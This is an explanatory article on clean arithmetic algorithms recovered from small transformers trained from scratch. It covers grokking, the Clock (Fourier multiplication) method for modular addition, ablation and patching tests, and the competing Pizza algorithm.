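# Clean arithmetic algorithms learned by small transformers trained from scratch

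## The tasks, the networks and what counts as a clean algorithm

Clean arithmetic algorithms are short, exact procedures that researchers have recovered from small neural networks trained only to do arithmetic. The networks are transformers, the type behind present-day language models, but most have only one to three layers, and most start training from random weights. Researchers study them as part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Arithmetic suits that purpose because anyone can compute the right answer to any question and work out in advance which questions are hard.

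Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer whose whole method can be described in a few lines: it turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations and reads off the sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four large language models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, and found that they do arithmetic with many separate neurons rather than a comparable procedure. Each neuron favours certain answers when the numbers fit some pattern. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The models reach the correct answer because enough of these partial rules favour it at once, which Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

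The small network learned a single operation on 113 symbols, whereas the large ones learned four operations as a by-product of predicting text. For a closer comparison, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers on ordinary addition of numbers with 5 to 15 digits and again recovered an exact procedure. So the contrast between the small and large networks is not only due to the small one learning an unusual kind of sum.

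### Two kinds of addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock (6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 2). Nanda and colleagues used the modulus 113, for which 55 + 71 = 126 leaves 13. Each of the two numbers has 113 possible values, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, few enough to test the network on all of them.

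The multi-digit addition task is ordinary addition with the answer written from left to right, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last pair of digits in the question. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units sum to 13, and the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, which in turn raises the hundreds from 9 to 10. If the last digit of the question were 3 instead of 8, the answer would be 998. A carry that travels through positions where each pair sums to 9 is called a carry cascade. A transformer that writes from the left has to resolve the whole cascade before it writes the first digit, whereas a pupil who works from the right has each carry by the time it is needed.

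How the input represents a number also matters. Transformers read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a number may be one token or several. In the modular network, each of the 113 numbers is its own token, an arbitrary symbol with no digits or given order. The network has to learn from the sums anything it encodes about 55 and 56 being neighbours. Quirke and colleagues gave their networks one token per digit, from a vocabulary of the ten digits, four operators and the equals sign. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. An explicit carry is natural when each digit is a separate token, but when a whole number is one token, nothing in the input marks where a carry would occur.

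### Inside a one-layer transformer

The network of Nanda and colleagues receives three tokens, "a b =", and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. A learned table, the embedding, assigns each token a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the position. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, $W_E$ for the table and $p_i$ for the position vector, this gives

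$$x_i = W_E t_i + p_i .$$

This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later part adds its output.

Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. The network has four attention heads. Each head $j$ scores how well each position matches the equals sign, converts the scores into weights $A_i^j$ that sum to 1, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of the vectors to the stream at the equals sign:

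$$x' = x_{=} + \sum_j W_O^j W_V^j \sum_i A_i^j x_i .$$

The matrices $W_V^j$ and $W_O^j$ determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. After that an MLP, a layer of 512 neurons, transforms the result at that one position:

$$x'' = x' + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x' + b).$$

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. A final matrix $W_U$ turns $x''$ into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

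These equations narrow the search for an algorithm. The embedding and the last matrix are linear, so on their own they could only add a term that depends on *a* to a term that depends on *b*. Modular addition needs *a* and *b* to interact, because whether an answer is correct for a given *a* depends on *b*. This interaction can arise only in the attention weights or the ReLU. Larger models repeat the attention and MLP in each layer. Those that write several digits run once for each digit and take their earlier output as further input.

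### Fixed tables, fresh data and grokking

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answer on a set of examples. For modular addition, this set is usually a fixed part of the addition table. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,800 sums, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the set), and tested on the rest. The training set was small enough to memorise, and the networks did so first. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

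Power, Burda and colleagues named this delayed jump in *Grokking* (2022). In their most striking run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half. For another operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, no network generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

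Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, strongly affects the outcome. Under it, a solution lasts only if training on the examples keeps reinforcing it, and solutions that need less total weight have an advantage. When Power and colleagues compared training methods on a table of permutations, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed relative to most alternatives. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other restraint. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also worked in some settings. This does not quite fit the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay but was 25 times as long as the standard run of Nanda and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities in training can have the same effect as weight decay.

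Grokking is a delay in generalisation, and is not a reliable sign that a network has learned a clean algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60 per cent or more of the table, the networks generalised without delay, and the one-layer ones still learned the rotation method. Grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression.

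Networks learning multi-digit addition can also be trained on fresh examples throughout. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a program can draw new ones at every step and almost never repeat a sum. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer this way and found no gap between training and test error, and therefore no grokking. Grokking returned when they restricted training to 700 fixed sums. Quirke and colleagues also drew fresh data at each step, and their training runs covered well under 1 per cent of the possible questions, so their networks could not have memorised the whole table. A network could still learn a rule that works for nearly all sums but fails on unusual ones, and random examples do little to correct such a rule. Quirke and colleagues therefore altered 60 per cent of their training data to include more of the hard cases.

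### Testing a claimed algorithm

A clean algorithm is a short, exact procedure that explains what each used part of a network does. It must hold on rare inputs as well as common ones, and it must still hold when those parts are directly altered. Accuracy alone cannot show that a network has learned one, because a stored copy of all 12,769 answers would also score 100 per cent on modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that even broad success in behaviour cannot reveal whether a model relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones.

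Researchers begin by describing the network. They look for regularities in its weights or activations (the values that its parts take on a given input) and measure how closely a formula fits them. A good fit shows that the structure is there and sometimes suggests an algorithm that nobody had anticipated, but it does not show that the network uses the structure. For example, the number embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' main network contained waves of six frequencies, but later parts made significant use of only five. A description may also fit well without being short. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important neurons in Llama3-8B, but the result was a long list of rules.

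To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they overwrite a part's output and record what fails. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over many inputs. They regard the mean as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. The result also depends on the measure used. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the path that bypasses the MLP in the modular network, accuracy did not change, but the loss (the training error) rose three- to fourfold from a very small starting value. Zero ablation of the attention heads, by contrast, left the network much worse than random guessing.

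Activation patching is more selective. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on "226 – 68 =", replaced the value of a single part with the stored one, and measured how far the probability moved from 158 towards 38. Patching a value from another prompt into a run that gives the right answer tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour, while patching a value from the correct run into one that gives a different answer tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

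The leading 1 in the answer to 555 + 448 requires that the upper pairs sum to 9 and that the units produce a carry. If two separate parts of a network encode these two facts, copying only one of them into a run on 222 + 333 leaves the answer unchanged, because the other condition still fails. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual rule of thumb that an unchanged output is a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. That conclusion would be wrong here. Duplicate parts cause the reverse problem. If two heads do the same work, removing either one alone does no visible harm, so both look idle. Quirke and colleagues found that their search by single ablations had missed a group of heads in their own networks that mattered only together.

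One remedy is to keep only the parts that the account names and ablate all the others. In a five-digit adder, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 parts, replaced the rest with averages and retained 0.94 of the original accuracy, while a random selection of the same size retained 0.00. A harsher form of ablation lowered the 0.94 to 0.62. The test shows that the named parts carry the computation, but not what they compute or whether a smaller set would do. Nikankin and colleagues applied a similar test to large language models and reached an average of 0.96, measured by the score of the correct answer, on the same circuits in which they then found the bag of heuristics. They tested only on sums that the models already got right, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of input tested.

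Rare inputs reveal the difference between an almost correct algorithm and a correct one. An earlier one-layer adder by Quirke and Barez reached 99 per cent accuracy, yet it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001 because it passed the carry from the units to the tens and no further. Such a fault barely affects the score on random tests. For ten-digit questions, Quirke and colleagues put the class with the deepest cascades at about 3 in 10,000, so a network that got only those wrong would still score 99.97 per cent. The extreme case in that class, a carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine higher positions, turns up about once in two billion random questions, because two random digits sum to 9 only one time in ten. Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million sums, which would almost certainly include no such case if the sums were random. Researchers therefore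 have to construct these cases deliberately, which requires a fairly definite idea of how the network adds.

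## Reading one network's weights: modular addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how one trained network adds modulo 113. Their "mainline model" is the one-layer transformer described above, trained on 30 per cent of the table with a weight decay of 1. They named the network's procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into sine and cosine waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called it the "Clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and much of the later literature uses that name.

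### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm treats the numbers 0 to 112 as points on a circle. For a whole-number frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

At $k = 1$ the numbers go round the circle once in their usual order, like the hours on a clock. At $k = 14$ each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, about 45 degrees, so the numbers go round 14 times before returning to the start. In both cases, adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. Whole turns don't change a position on the circle, so sums with the same remainder after division by 113 land on the same point.

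The embedding table performs the first step, representing each point by its two coordinates. At each of a handful of key frequencies $w_k$, these are $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for the first number, $a$, and $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for the second, $b$.

The network then needs the point at the angle $w_k(a+b)$. Adding the coordinates of the two points does not give it. Two standard trigonometric identities do, but they require multiplication. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles, they are

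$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

Every term on the right multiplies a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. The linear parts of the network cannot compute these products.

In the last step the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by turning the combined point back through the angle of $c$:

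$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

The step is linear because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each candidate $c$, so the network can store them as weights. The result is 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. It is less than 1 for every other candidate. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

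### A worked example

The mainline model uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, $a = 50$ and $b = 80$ add to 130, which is 17 modulo 113. Dividing 14 × 50 = 700 by 113 leaves a remainder of 22, so at frequency 14 the number 50 sits 22/113 of a turn around the circle, at 70.1 degrees. The same calculation puts 80 at −31.9 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.341, 0.940) and (0.849, −0.528). The identities give 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.79, for the cosine of the sum and about 0.62 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 17, at 38.2 degrees.

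The table below gives the scores of four candidates if all five frequencies have equal weight. The trained network weights them somewhat unequally.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

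The scores are symmetric around 17, so 16 and 18 have the same low score, and 1 and 33 have the same high score. The last two are the highest-scoring wrong answers, 2.41 below the correct answer.

Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the correct answer, 17, from 25, which scores 0.998. Any other single frequency has the same weakness because 113 is prime, so the numbers always occupy 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, with two wrong candidates 1/113 of a turn from the correct one. At frequency 1 these are 16 and 18. In exact arithmetic one frequency would still get every sum right, but small errors in the waves can erase its margin of only 0.0015. Using several frequencies helps because a candidate close to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another.

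The margin also determines how large the weights must be. The mainline model's test loss is $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which requires the correct logit to exceed the next-highest logits by about 16. With five equal frequencies, the network can reach this gap by multiplying each cosine by about 7. With one frequency, the factor would have to exceed 10,000, and weight decay penalizes weights that large. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that if a network's frequencies are random, the number needed for a good margin grows at most logarithmically with the modulus. In their experiments, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, and single-frequency solutions were rare.

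An experiment on a recurrent network, which reads its tokens one after another and has no attention, illustrates the effect of the margin. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the same 30 per cent task with modulus 113. The trained network used six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing them cumulatively reduced accuracy to 87.3 per cent after the third, 28.3 per cent after the fourth and 6.2 per cent after the fifth.

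### Evidence from the weights, the neurons and ablations

Nanda and colleagues support their account with four lines of evidence. The first is that almost everything in the network is periodic, a regularity unlikely to arise by chance. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a table of values into waves, to the embedding table. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 had more than negligible size, including the five key frequencies that the later parts of the network use. The attention weights and the neurons they inspected are also periodic. When they split the logits into products of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, only 20 of the 12,769 components were significant. These were the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency.

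Their second line of evidence concerns the map from the neurons to the logits. The path that bypasses the MLP contributes little, so the matrix $W_L = W_U W_{out}$ describes nearly all of this map. The matrix has 113 rows and 512 columns, so its rank, the number of independent combinations of neurons it uses, could be as high as 113, but it is approximately 10. A sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size.

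If the network uses this algorithm, the neurons' output along each of these ten directions should be a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured a coefficient of 44.6 on the product of the two cosines and −43.6 on the product of the two sines. These are close to the coefficients of equal size and opposite sign that the identity requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explains between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance. A sum of five cosines with five fitted weights explains 95 per cent of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits over all questions and candidates.

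The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation is explained by a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which contains single waves and products of two waves. Neurons that share a frequency, such as the 44 of frequency 14, also affect the logits almost only through the sine and cosine of that frequency. The computation therefore runs in five largely separate channels. The remaining 79 neurons fit this description less well.

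Finally, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation or replaced them with what the algorithm specifies. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the mainline model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies in the MLP | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
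| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that $W_L$ reads | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove these ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the clearest result, since without these directions the network does worse than a uniform guess. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The loss falls by up to 80 per cent in the middle rows, but the absolute improvement is tiny because the unaltered network already gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999998. These improvements mean that the parts outside the algorithm are unnecessary and add a little noise.

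Most of these changes act on the logits or on the last step before them. They confirm the form of the output and the directions that carry it, but they don't show how the earlier parts of the network produce the waves in $a+b$. Replacing the 433 neurons with polynomials tests an earlier step, but Nanda and colleagues fitted those polynomials to the neurons' own activations. The replacement therefore confirms that the fits are accurate without explaining how the network produces those activations.

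### Where the network multiplies

Later papers disagree about which part of the network computes the products. Nanda and colleagues, who first described the algorithm, place this step in both the attention and the MLP, and their analysis of the four heads shows how the work is divided between the two.

A head at the equals sign gives $a$ some weight $A$ and $b$ the weight $1 - A$, because the weight on the equals sign itself is negligible. If $v(a)$ is the content that the head copies from $a$, its output is

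$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big).$$

In the mainline model, $A - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is itself close to a difference of waves, such as a multiple of $\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b)$ with a similar term in sines. This form explains about 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in each head's attention. If the copied content also contains $\cos(w_k a)$, the last part of the output includes

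$$\big(\cos(w_k a)-\cos(w_k b)\big)^2 = \cos^2(w_k a) + \cos^2(w_k b) - 2\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b).$$

The final term is one of the products that the identities require. The derivation assumes that the attention weight is linear in the underlying scores, although softmax is curved. Nanda and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the curve with a straight line, and the loss fell slightly, to $2.12 \times 10^{-7}$.

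Only two of the four heads form products in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so when one attends more to $a$, the other attends more to $b$ by the same amount. Because they also copy almost identical content, their outputs add up to $v(a) + v(b)$ and the products cancel. Nanda and colleagues conclude that this pair only amplifies the waves from the embedding table, and they speculate that the network needs this because weight decay keeps the embeddings so small.

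Attention thus supplies almost no products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, but the neurons contain products at all five frequencies, so the MLP must form the missing ones. A ReLU can do this because it is nonlinear. Applying it to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ produces products of the two waves, much as squaring $x + y$ produces the term $2xy$.

Later descriptions each keep only half of this account. Zhong and colleagues write that the algorithm relies on attention to multiply, and McCracken and colleagues summarise the original finding in the same way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, attribute the multiplication to the MLP. They also object that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The objection is fair, because the argument from the missing products shows that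 the neurons multiply but not how, and the polynomial fits only describe the result.

Other networks can divide the work differently. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that has to look up the values of variables before adding them. Attention fetches the two numbers and passes them to the network's only MLP, which computes the modular sum. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image-generating model that adds numbers presented as pictures. Products such as $\cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$ become dominant in its feed-forward layer, the counterpart of the MLP.

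### Progress measures and the phases of training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track how the algorithm developed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's visible performance stays flat.

The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It falls once the algorithm begins to work, even if memorised answers still spoil the network's output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies instead. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only a little if the network relies on memorisation, but a great deal if it relies on the algorithm.

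These measures divide the mainline model's training into three phases. In the memorisation phase, up to about epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies.

Training loss and test loss barely change during circuit formation, which lasts from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. But the excluded loss rises, which means that performance on the training examples increasingly depends on the key frequencies. The restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of the squared weights declines.

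In the cleanup phase, from about epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, the test loss suddenly drops, the weights shrink sharply, and the embedding table and $W_L$ concentrate on far fewer frequencies. On this account, grokking occurs after most of the algorithm has formed, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with it. The accuracy figures support this order, since the network already answered unseen questions better during training when Nanda and colleagues restricted it to the key frequencies.

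Nanda and colleagues tested the role of weight decay in further runs. In a typical run without it, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking. They also tried a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which never produced grokking. They suggest that such a penalty favours solutions that use few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm spreads its work over many. That explanation is a guess, and explaining why training favours sine waves requires a separate theory.

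Researchers can compute the two measures for earlier stages of training only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues mention that computing the excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value would avoid this. Neither version predicts when the jump will come. In five runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, memorisation always ended near epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup varied in length.

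### How far the result extends beyond one network

The four other seeds led to the same kind of solution, each with three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This variation is expected with a prime modulus, because multiplying every number by the same factor can turn any frequency into any other and leaves all the sums correct. In *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, the 2022 forum post that preceded the paper, Nanda describes the 56 frequencies as separate solutions that lie far apart in the space of possible weights. In all four networks, removing the key frequencies made the loss worse than a uniform guess, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

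Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of data, the depth, the modulus and the type of weight regularisation. The table below covers the networks that generalised. Its last column gives the share of variance in the logits explained by a sum of cosines at the key frequencies.

| Variation | Networks | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 40 to 90 per cent of the table | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9 to 99.0% |
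| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0 to 91.8% |
| Modulus 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5 to 98.2% |
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2 to 98.5% |
| Dropout at rate 0.5 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1 to 89.4% |
| Dropout at rate 0.2 | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3 to 74.2% |

They conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. The networks with modulus 109 match the formula as closely as the mainline model does, but the two-layer networks match it less closely. The lowest figure in the first row belongs to the network trained on 80 per cent of the addition table, for which the analysis identified only two key frequencies. That network answers more than 99.95 per cent of the test questions correctly, but the formula leaves over a third of the variation in its logits unexplained. In the networks trained with dropout, the embeddings are not concentrated on a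 few frequencies.

The training conditions also had to suit the modulus. With modulus 53, no network generalised until Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay setting from 1 to 5. With modulus 401, where 30 per cent of the table is about 48,000 sums, the networks generalised immediately instead of grokking. The published comparison includes no fits for them.

The detailed study of the mainline model shows that ordinary training can produce a compact trigonometric algorithm, and that people can recover it from the weights and confirm it by interfering with the network. It cannot show how common the algorithm is. The wider comparison helps with that, but it mostly measures waves in the neurons' output and in the logits. Nanda and colleagues report the analysis of individual heads only for the mainline model, so their finding about how attention and the MLP divide the multiplication covers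 only that network. In a later review of the forum post, Nanda acknowledged that the team had not fully understood some details of the model.

Networks with similar waves may also use different algorithms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Li trained networks of the same dimensions in which most weights could take only two or three values. The networks grokked under weight decay and showed a few prominent frequencies, with more noise than in the original. Li left open which algorithm they had learned, because Zhong and colleagues had already shown that a network can place numbers on circles and combine them without the Clock's multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

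## Comparing architectures: Clock, Pizza and whether they are one algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$, which a one-layer transformer can do in only two places, one of which is attention. Zhong and colleagues tested whether networks would still learn the Clock if their attention could not adapt to the input. The networks learned addition modulo 59, but many of them used a different procedure, named the "Pizza", which averages two points on a circle instead of adding their angles. Later papers explained how the MLP carries out this procedure and questioned whether it differs from the Clock at all. The dispute matters for understanding how much a clean algorithm depends on the task and how much it depends on the network's design.

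### From fixed to learned attention

An ordinary attention head computes its weights from the input. Zhong and colleagues mixed these weights with constant ones:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J.$$

Here $M$ is the head's table of attention weights, $J$ is a table filled with ones, and the attention rate $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is a standard transformer. At $\alpha = 0$ every head copies equally from both positions, whatever the numbers are, so the MLP receives little more than the sum of the two embedding vectors, $E_a + E_b$, and an extra copy of the second number from the residual stream.

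Most of the networks had one layer, 512 neurons and a width of 128. They were trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs. Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority that made any mistakes on the remaining pairs, so their comparison covers only networks that add correctly. Telling the procedures apart therefore requires looking at the networks' internals or the exact size of their logits.

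### The Pizza procedure

The Pizza begins like the Clock, with each number at a point on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/59$. The network then takes the midpoint of the two points. By the standard formulas for sums of sines and cosines, it lies at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket on the right is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front pulls this point towards the centre, and moves it to the opposite side when the cosine is negative. The midpoints of all pairs with the same remainder therefore lie on one line through the centre. The 59 lines, one for each possible answer, divide the disc into thin slices, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

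To read off the answer, the network has to treat the two ends of each line as equivalent. Doubling the angle does this, because two opposite directions differ by half a turn, which becomes a full turn. A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and differ most in between. At 22.5 degrees, for example, the left side is 0.54 and the right side 0.71. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, this gives approximately $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b))$. The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as in the Clock, and the logit of a candidate $c$ is

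$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues prove that any sum of sines and cosines of the two angles that treats $a$ and $b$ alike is the product of $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ and a function of $a+b$. A network that only adds the two embeddings therefore cannot avoid this factor before the first ReLU.

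### The blind spot

The factor is smallest when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other. For example, $a = 30$ and $b = 1$ differ by 29. At frequency 1 they are at 183.1 and 6.1 degrees, so their midpoint is almost at the centre and the factor is only 0.027. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and in exact arithmetic the correct answer, 31, still scores highest. But its score is only about 0.00015 above those of 30 and 32, a gap that a small error in the waves could erase.

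At frequency 2 the same numbers sit next to each other, at 6.1 and 12.2 degrees, and the factor is 0.999. The table gives the factor for five differences.

| Frequency | $a-b=0$ | 10 | 15 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.027 | 0.530 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.027 | 0.735 | 0.999 | 0.080 |

Frequency 2 also has a blind spot, at a difference of 15, where frequency 1 still works well. Pairing frequency 1 with frequency 3 would work poorly, because both are weak at a difference of 29. A frequency's double always covers its blind spot, because doubling all angles brings together numbers that were half a turn apart.

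Zhong and colleagues observed the blind spot directly in a network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle in its embedding table, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the network got every answer wrong at certain differences. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. A network with full attention answered every question correctly with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

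The constant-attention network also had three further circles, each at double the frequency of a main one. Zhong and colleagues call these "accompanying pizzas". They need no angle doubling. At frequency $2k$ the midpoint already lies in the direction $w(a+b)$ and has the factor $\cos(w(a-b))$, which is close to −1 exactly where the main circle fails. If the network subtracts this term, the accompanying circle contributes

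$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For $a-b=29$ at frequency 1, the coefficient is +0.999. When $a=b$, it is −1, which works against the correct answer, so the network must give this term less weight than the main one. The main factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. Adding the correction at a quarter of the main term's weight keeps the combined factor between 0.25 and 0.75, and adding it at half the weight keeps it between 0.5 and 0.75. The better this correction works, the more a Pizza's output resembles a Clock's.

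Removing the accompanying circles from the trained network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. The effect was larger early in training. In another run, removing one such circle after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form to cover the blind spots and that weight decay later prunes them.

### Two measures for telling them apart

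Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, $E_a$ and $E_b$, over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The measure is 1 if the two directions always coincide.

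For an ideal Clock, the gradient for $E_a$ points at the angle $w(c-b)$ and the gradient for $E_b$ at $w(c-a)$. Their cosine similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs. A network that responds only to $E_a + E_b$ scores exactly 1. The network with full attention scored 0.33 and the one with constant attention 0.99. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention already limits the MLP's input almost entirely to the sum of the embeddings.

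Distance irrelevance concerns the logit of the correct answer. Let $L_{a,b}$ be this logit for each pair. The measure is

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ over all pairs}}.$$

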